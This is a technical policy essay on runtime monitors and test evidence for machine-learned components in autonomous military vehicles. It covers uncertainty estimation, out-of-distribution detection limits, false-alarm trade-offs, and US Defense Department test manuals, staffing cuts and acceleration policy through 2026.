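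*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends more caution because using machine learning in the guards, the parts that check for violations, may make their behavior unverifiable. The guards also need stronger assurance than the learned sensor they protect, so the paper considers it reasonable to build them without machine learning. One example is a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. A photocell could do the same for the supply vehicle at dusk, but it would not help with wire.

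Many learned monitors rely on a network's own confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty under distribution shift, using text, advertising data, and images that they blurred, rotated or otherwise distorted by increasing amounts. With every method, the estimates became less reliable as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably carry over to distorted data. Averaging several separately trained networks generally worked best, but it reduced the problem without removing it. The difficulty is not specific to these older networks, because developers calibrate confidence against the data they have, and that does not guarantee calibration on different data.

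A detector must learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked, more generally, whether any learning method is sure to approach the best possible performance as the number of examples grows.

Researchers have proved that, in general, no detector can learn to identify unfamiliar inputs reliably if they overlap with familiar ones. For instance, if a distant wire is too thin to change any pixel, a track with the wire and a track without it produce the same image, and no monitor that uses only the image can tell them apart. The researchers also proved that, even without overlap, many kinds of detector cannot learn to handle every possible kind of unfamiliar input.

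Fang and colleagues also proved that learning is possible under narrower conditions. In one case, the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the family of detectors can draw almost any boundary between them. Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that this result is of little use for a camera. In practice, engineers have to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, which is difficult if nobody can list them.

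### Learning when to abstain

A more hopeful result comes from *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), in which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved that a learner can make few mistakes even on inputs an opponent has chosen freely, if it is allowed to give no answer.

The method starts with labeled training examples and a batch of unlabeled new ones. It trains one classifier, then searches for a second that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new ones. The system abstains wherever the two disagree. The search continues until no classifier that agrees on the training examples disagrees on many of the remaining new ones. If the true rule belongs to the family of classifiers under consideration, it must agree with the training examples. Many mistakes on the remaining examples would therefore have shown up as disagreement, and the system would have abstained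 on them.

This answers part of the displacement argument, because nobody has to list the unfamiliar inputs. But the guarantee has several conditions:

- The true rule must belong to a family of limited complexity, which the theory measures with a number *d*.
- The correct label for a given input must not change between training and use.
- In the basic version, the learner must have the new examples, without their labels, before it answers. A vehicle has to respond to each image as it arrives. A further version covers later examples, provided that they come from the same source as the batch.
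- The system must be free to abstain as often as necessary on unfamiliar inputs. The method promises few abstentions only on inputs like those in training.

The number of examples needed is also a problem. With *n* training examples and *n* new ones, the guaranteed rates of error and of needless abstention shrink roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). Reducing them to 1/1,000 requires *n* to be about a million times *d*. For a simple rule with *d* = 10, that means 10 million examples. For a large neural network, *d* is usually at least comparable to the number of parameters, so a network with two million parameters would need trillions of examples. Real networks often do better than such guarantees suggest, but engineers who rely on that have to go back to measuring performance.

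The supply vehicle could abstain by stopping. In the desert, where every image is unfamiliar, the method would allow it to never move.

### Shared blind spots

If one cause disables both the camera and the monitor, the miss rate can't be lower than the share of failures due to that cause. Suppose 5 percent of the camera software's failures happen because low sun shines straight into the lens, and the monitor uses the same camera. Then *q* is at least 0.05, however well the monitor handles other failures. With *p* at 1/1,000, the rate of undetected failures is at least 1 in 20,000 runs.

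Separate training doesn't remove blind spots that come from the data. At the 2019 workshop, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, listed things that a widely used image network systematically missed, including children standing next to adults, people in khaki trousers, and bare legs. The network may have missed bare legs because its developers had collected their images in winter. A second network trained on the same images would probably miss them too.

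Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, as Terrosi and colleagues did with a laser scanner. John Launchbury, another speaker at the workshop, suggested looking for evidence from unrelated sources. If satellite navigation puts a vehicle in the United States but all the radio stations are in Arabic, the navigation signal is probably false. But two different sensors can still share a weakness, as dust both blocks a camera's view and scatters laser light.

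Otherwise separate channels can also fail together if they share equipment. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor method of filtering out false spikes in sensor data. If a main channel and its monitor both used data from such a filter, they would act on the same wrong numbers.

### The price of a cautious monitor

A monitor that stops the vehicle on every run has a miss rate of zero. In practice, engineers have to choose a threshold, and a lower miss rate usually means more false alarms. Suppose the vehicle makes 100,000 deliveries, and that without a monitor 100 of them would end in a collision:

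| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Collisions | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 1% | 1 | 999 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1 | 4,995 |

The cautious setting prevents 0.9 collisions on average but causes 3,996 more needless stops, so it is worthwhile only if a collision is at least 4,400 times as bad as a needless stop. That may well be true on a quiet road. Ellis and colleagues observed that for a commercial vehicle, stopping unnecessarily probably does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. Under artillery fire, a needless stop might lead to the loss of the vehicle and its load.

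Even at the normal setting, ten alarms out of eleven are false, which can slow the people who respond to them. At the workshop, Julian Goldman described a hospital scenario in which a nurse watches the blood oxygen readings of patients who control their own doses of painkiller. The alarm often sounds because a patient has gripped the bed or a phone. One day a relative presses the dose button while a patient is asleep. The alarm sounds, but after so many false ones the nurse responds slowly, and the patient dies of an overdose. Goldman proposed monitoring two signals and acting only when both are abnormal. That would reduce false alarms but miss any emergency that affected only one signal.

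Designers may also suppress an alarm because they expect it to be false. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that controlled the movement of fuel between tanks was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent monitor measured the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored it because it was designed to accept the monitor's alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby thought this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. They would have had the monitor check how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and was unlikely to cause false alarms.

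A monitor can therefore need evidence on two separate questions. Littlewood and Rushby estimated that if a false alarm would be disastrous, the chance of a fault that causes false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests also show that such alarms would be rare. If an alarm only prompts pilots to work through a checklist, a much weaker claim is enough.

### Who monitors the monitor

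If engineers don't trust the monitor, they could add a second one to catch what the first misses. If the second monitor misses a share *r* of those cases, it would reduce undetected failures to a share *pqr* of runs. But testing it requires cases where the camera software and the first monitor have both failed, and with *p* and *q* at 1/1,000 that happens once in a million runs. Even showing that *r* is at most 1/10 takes about 30 such cases. At their natural rate, that would take 30 million runs, ten times as many as testing the first monitor required.

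Each added layer is harder to test than the one before it, because the situations in which it matters are rarer, and also stranger, which makes them harder to create realistically. More layers may still make the vehicle safer, but the evidence for each new layer is weaker.

The regress can end at something that doesn't depend on counting failures, such as a proof about a simple program, or a physical limit like a motor too weak to drive the vehicle faster than 25 km/h. It might also end at a person, but people miss things too, especially when most alarms are false. Or the decision authority may accept the remaining risk.

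A proof also leaves some doubt. Littlewood and Rushby considered it credible that a carefully verified channel has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. These figures are expert judgments, and Littlewood and Rushby had no experience assessing such probabilities.

### Where the burden shrinks and where it moves

Whether a monitor saves work depends mainly on whether engineers can support its calculation without collecting natural failures, and whether the quantity it measures tracks the danger in conditions nobody listed.

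| What the monitor checks | Main evidence | What happens to the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a command exceeds 25 km/h | Proof from the code | It almost disappears |
| Whether an F-16 is about to hit mapped ground | Aerodynamics, one well-tested maneuver and a survey of the terrain | It shrinks |
| Whether the supply vehicle can stop before the nearest solid surface | Proof of the calculation, and trials of the brakes and scanner | It shrinks for solid obstacles and moves to the scanner for wire and ditches |
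| Whether images differ from the training images | A measured false alarm rate, and miss rates only for the kinds of image that engineers have tried | It moves to the monitor |
| Whether the mission will succeed, as in DARPA's CAML program | Comparison of ratings with results | It moves to the ratings, and returns with each new version |
| Any danger, where stopping may be as bad as continuing | Evidence about both misses and false alarms | It may grow |

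Designers can sometimes change which row they are in. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers increasingly try to make AI itself safe when they should concentrate on using it safely. For example, engineers might send the supply vehicle along a route that a crewed truck has just driven, or fit guards that keep wire out of its axles. The guards would greatly reduce the harm from a coil of wire that both the camera and the scanner missed, and the engineers could test them by driving over wire.

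## What current Pentagon test rules let a monitor count for

Even if engineers proved that the supply vehicle's monitor always worked, the Army could not drop the camera trials on its own, because Pentagon rules govern how programs test. According to slides on these rules from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, and guidebooks explain how.

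The main manual for learning systems is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, as the supply vehicle's camera software did, because test procedures are most mature there. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The department intends to update the manual when procedures for testing these systems mature. Until then, the general instruction on operational testing still covers them, but their testers have no equivalent manual.

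### Test data that developers never see

The manual divides the examples for a learned component into four sets. Developers train the component on the first and tune it with the second. They share the third with the testers so both can measure the finished component the same way. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three, and it must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input. Testers are also supposed to enlarge it over time.

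This rule makes it more likely that somebody will think to test a coil of wire. A tester who remembers an exercise in which wire stopped a truck can add pictures of it without telling the developers. If the camera software then recognizes the wire in all 300 independent pictures, it probably misses less than 1 percent of wire in similar scenes. But the result is weak evidence of how well it recognizes a fallen power cable, and the set can't include objects that none of the testers thought of. If the developers retrain the software on the pictures it got wrong, those pictures no longer provide independent evidence.

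The manual suggests judging whether test data are adequate by measuring how much they differ from the training data and how closely they match the environment in which the system will operate. A monitor could similarly compare live images in the field with images from the trials to detect when the trials no longer represent current conditions. The manual requires monitoring but doesn't connect it to these measures.

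### Monitoring that leads to more tests

Four provisions deal with monitoring after fielding. The last two concern data drift (distribution shift that develops over time) and automatic responses to poor performance.

| Provision | Who is responsible | Stated effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to identify and address changes in the design or environment | Those who write the program's test strategy | The changes may require more tests |
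| Criteria that trigger tests and performance reports after fielding | Program manager | More tests when a criterion is met |
| Timely detection of data drift | Test organizations | None |
| Support for monitoring, such as automatic alerts, disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode | Test organizations | None |

Under these rules, a supply vehicle that moved from a forest to a desert might need a new operational test. No clause in the manual lets a program use a monitor to justify less testing before fielding. The manual also sets no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate for an alert system, and it mentions automatic disengagement as an example rather than a requirement. This fits the milder of the 2015 strategy's two definitions of runtime assurance, in which monitoring supplements offline tests.

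Risk assessments help determine the scope of testing, so a program manager might argue that a verified monitor makes collisions less likely and that fewer collision trials are needed. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions for programs on the office's oversight list. But testers must still evaluate the learned component together with the rest of the system and its users, and judge whether the unit can do its mission.

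The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected envelope. Accurate ratings of its own chance of success might help the supply vehicle do well in that evaluation, but the manual doesn't mention systems that make such estimates, and the rules give no separate credit for them.

The policy for autonomous weapons combines runtime requirements with testing in a similar way. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, reviewers must verify before formal development that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else ask for further orders or stop. They must also verify that realistic tests are planned. Before fielding, the program must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior found in later operations.

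### A wrapper that makes tests safer

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, published in September 2025, adds numbers to the old argument about test coverage by estimating that weather, terrain, traffic, teammates and enemy actions could easily combine into billions to trillions of conditions. Its recommendations include statistical test design, automated searches for failures, and more testing after fielding, and it doesn't conclude that programs should test less.

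The guidebook covers runtime assurance in its section on carrying out tests. It describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the software, with the authority to intervene and bring the system to a safe condition. The wrapper's first use is to protect the vehicle during trials. Testers could drive the supply vehicle at barrels in thick dust without much fear of wrecking it, and they could try several versions of the driving software inside the same wrapper. They could therefore run more tests, and riskier ones, before fielding.

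If testers counted only collisions, they would miss the camera software mistakes that the wrapper corrected, so they would also need to record every intervention. The wrapper might also depend on something that exists only at the test site, such as a map showing the position of every barrel. A thousand successful interventions with that map would not show that the vehicle's laser scanner could do the same job on a supply route.

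The guidebook lists several drawbacks. Runtime assurance makes the design more complex and uses computing power, which may slow the system. A safety boundary with many dimensions may be hard to define and to check in real time. The program also needs more verification and validation. These warnings conflict with the guidebook's statement that runtime assurance allows safe exploration "without the risk of catastrophic failures". That statement is true only if the boundary is correct and the wrapper works.

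The guidebook creates another difficulty by allowing machine learning in the part that detects anomalies. A network with fixed parameters can be deterministic, always producing the same output for the same input, but this doesn't make it easy to verify.

One of the guidebook's case studies shows why that verification is needed. A team of experts analyzed the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after it had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before its flight test. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The protection meant to keep the aircraft within its limits was inadequate. The procedures for passing control between people and software were sometimes ambiguous, and the maneuver meant to make the handover safe might have been dangerous. Some of the faults were therefore in parts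 that runtime assurance depends on.

The guidebook more explicitly allows reduced testing under code isolation, in which developers keep critical software separate from the rest. Testers can then examine changes to noncritical software less thoroughly. A program manager might claim that the supply vehicle's camera software is noncritical because an isolated monitor prevents collisions. That claim would be weak, since the guidebook also counts software as critical if the mission depends on it, and the vehicle can't deliver anything without recognizing obstacles. Code isolation also reduces testing only for later changes, not for the original system.

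### What testers have to show about a monitor

The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems treats runtime assurance as part of the system that troops will use. In it, the Department of Defense acknowledges that runtime assurance can make a system much more robust but can also complicate developmental testing considerably. The monitor it describes assesses whether the learned component is dependable for the current input. It might check whether the input or system state was rare in training, whether the output is unusual, or whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. None of these checks measures physical danger directly, as a check of stopping distance would.

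Testers have to verify that:

- the monitor reliably recognizes, in real time, when the learned component is dependable and when it isn't
- control passes to the fallback, and back again, quickly and reliably
- the fallback does the mission adequately when it takes over
- the parts don't behave harmfully in combination
- any human who serves as the fallback is not too tired, inattentive, slow or biased for the task
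- the whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available

The mission requirement is especially demanding because a supply vehicle can't make deliveries while it is stopped. The guidebook states that these tasks are in addition to measuring the learned component's own performance, so a program that adds a monitor has more to demonstrate before fielding. It advises testers to tell developers early how a planned monitor would affect cost and schedule. That is sensible, because a program with only months available has little use for a monitor whose miss rate takes years to measure.

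### Certification one task at a time

The autonomy guidebook offers other ways to cope with incomplete testing. One is task-based certification, in which the department would approve a system for a few tasks and add more as evidence accumulated, much as human operators earn qualifications in stages. Testers would judge whether the system could perform each task in realistic scenarios instead of passing or failing it on each requirement separately.

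The supply vehicle's requirement covers day and dusk, each in dry weather, rain or dust, for six combinations. Suppose the Army wants a failure rate below 1 percent in each. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about 300 successful runs per combination, or 50 hours at ten minutes a run. It could approve the vehicle for dry daylight after the first 50 hours and use it while testing the other five combinations, but testing all six would still take 300 hours.

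The comparison with human qualifications has limits. A driver who passes a test on dry and flooded tracks can probably handle a puddle, but a learned component's success in dry weather and heavy rain is weaker evidence that it will cope with drizzle. According to the guidebook, realistic scenarios are hard to develop and judging performance can be subjective.

If the vehicle is approved only for dry weather, a monitor could detect rain and make the vehicle stop or call the operator. Showing that a rain sensor works takes far simpler evidence than showing that the camera software works in rain. With the monitor, the Army could postpone the rain trials, but it would still have to complete them before using the vehicle in rain.

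### Testing that continues in service

In continuous testing, contractors, government testers and operators share one process that starts early in development and continues after fielding. The guidebook recommends automated tests, simulations, trials with real hardware connected to simulators, and monitoring of systems in service. According to the guidebook, however, contracts may not provide for this, the work becomes harder as systems grow, and current policy doesn't always support it.

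Once a system is fielded, the guidebook recommends recording its performance, testing it regularly in difficult scenarios, and having "red teams" try to make it fail. The reasons given are that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many serious failures are very rare. Fifty supply vehicles making four deliveries a day would complete 3,000 deliveries in 15 days. If none failed, the failure rate in actual use would probably be below 1 in 1,000 deliveries. No proving ground could offer such realistic conditions. But soldiers would bear the consequences of any failures, and a unit under fire might not report every near miss.

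Continued testing is most important for components that learn in the field. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, yet it could affect the vehicle on any brown terrain. A monitor that only checked stopping distances would raise no alarm. Testers might discover the change by repeating an earlier trial on bare soil.

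Assurance cases can combine all this evidence. The guidebook recommends recording "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false, along with the response to each. For the claim that the supply vehicle stops before obstacles, one defeater would be that the laser scanner can't reliably detect wire. The monitor's proof would still support the claim for solid obstacles, but the program would have to add evidence about wire or narrow the claim. The guidebook warns that a complete case takes a lot of work and that it is hard to calculate how much confidence to place in the whole argument.

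The guidebook also lists the website of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program as a resource for testing AI components, so developmental test officials knew of the research too.

### The test office in late 2026

The manual still appears to be in force, without an extension to generative AI, though the evidence is modest. The operational test office's undated page, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, lists a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems among five that accompany the instruction. The department has continued to issue other test rules, including a cyber testing manual (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). It may soon change the AI manual, since GAO reported that the department planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of 2026.

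The office behind the manual has become much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and an end to contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarizes a GAO report. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025. The office's oversight list shrank 35 percent, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the department had canceled them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

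A learning system that leaves the list should still follow the manual, but the director no longer reviews and approves its test plans under the procedures for listed programs. GAO found that the remaining staff had more programs to cover, often outside their fields. It concluded that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were more likely to reach troops, though it didn't identify any that had. The staff cuts also make it harder to rely on monitoring, because someone has to decide what each report of data drift means and whether a new test is needed.

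In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested the office's removal of its test reports from public view. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, but outsiders can no longer check whether fielded learning systems perform as the department claims.

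The manual also calls for the department's chief AI office to issue guidance and methods for testing AI. By February 2026, the unit that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to another GAO study covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to UA.News' *GAO: Pentagon filled 3 of 10 AI oversight positions*. Officials didn't expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. By November, the chief AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts were urging it to publish more about its work, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

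### The case for speed and the case for independent tests

Hegseth has argued that slow fielding is itself dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, Military Times reported. At SpaceX headquarters, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the War Department. He had set up a team authorized to waive requirements that are not in statute.

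The department's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, extended this approach across the department. It set up a Barrier Removal Board with that authority over testing, contracting and hiring, and required the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The manual's rules on independent test data and monitoring plans look like department policy rather than law, so the board could presumably waive them, though it could not waive operational tests that Congress requires by law.

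Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, also stressed the pace of change in May 2026, describing an "amazing advancement in AI" every month, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). The department's AI users had increased from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. A year-long test may produce results for a model that nobody uses any more.

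The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed speeding up the tests themselves. An uncrewed vehicle's failure on a range puts fewer lives at risk because nobody is aboard, so the department could adapt its test-safety rules. The supply vehicle's testers might then spend less time on precautions and more time driving it at barrels.

Defenders of independent testing reply that speed is useless if the equipment fails. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging". Warren and Norcross argued that the office's published findings help ensure the department fixes serious faults before they injure or kill service members. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Military Times that Congress has much less information for its decisions without the reports, and that defunding the office would cost more than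 it saved.

The War on the Rocks commentary supports removing many of the old barriers but warns that a 30-day deadline may defeat its own purpose, because operators may learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails. The department also missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so waiving requirements had not been enough to deliver them on time.

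The commentary reports that US Central Command used Claude, a language model, to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The manual does not apply to this kind of AI. A simple monitor could check whether proposed coordinates lie in a prohibited area, but not whether a building contains enemy soldiers.

Hegseth's trade between two risks makes sense only if somebody measures both. Suppose crewed trucks on a dangerous route lose three drivers in every 10,000 deliveries. An uncrewed vehicle would save lives if it killed fewer than three people in the same number of deliveries. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 10,000 representative runs without an accident that would have killed someone. At ten minutes a run, ten vehicles could finish in a week.
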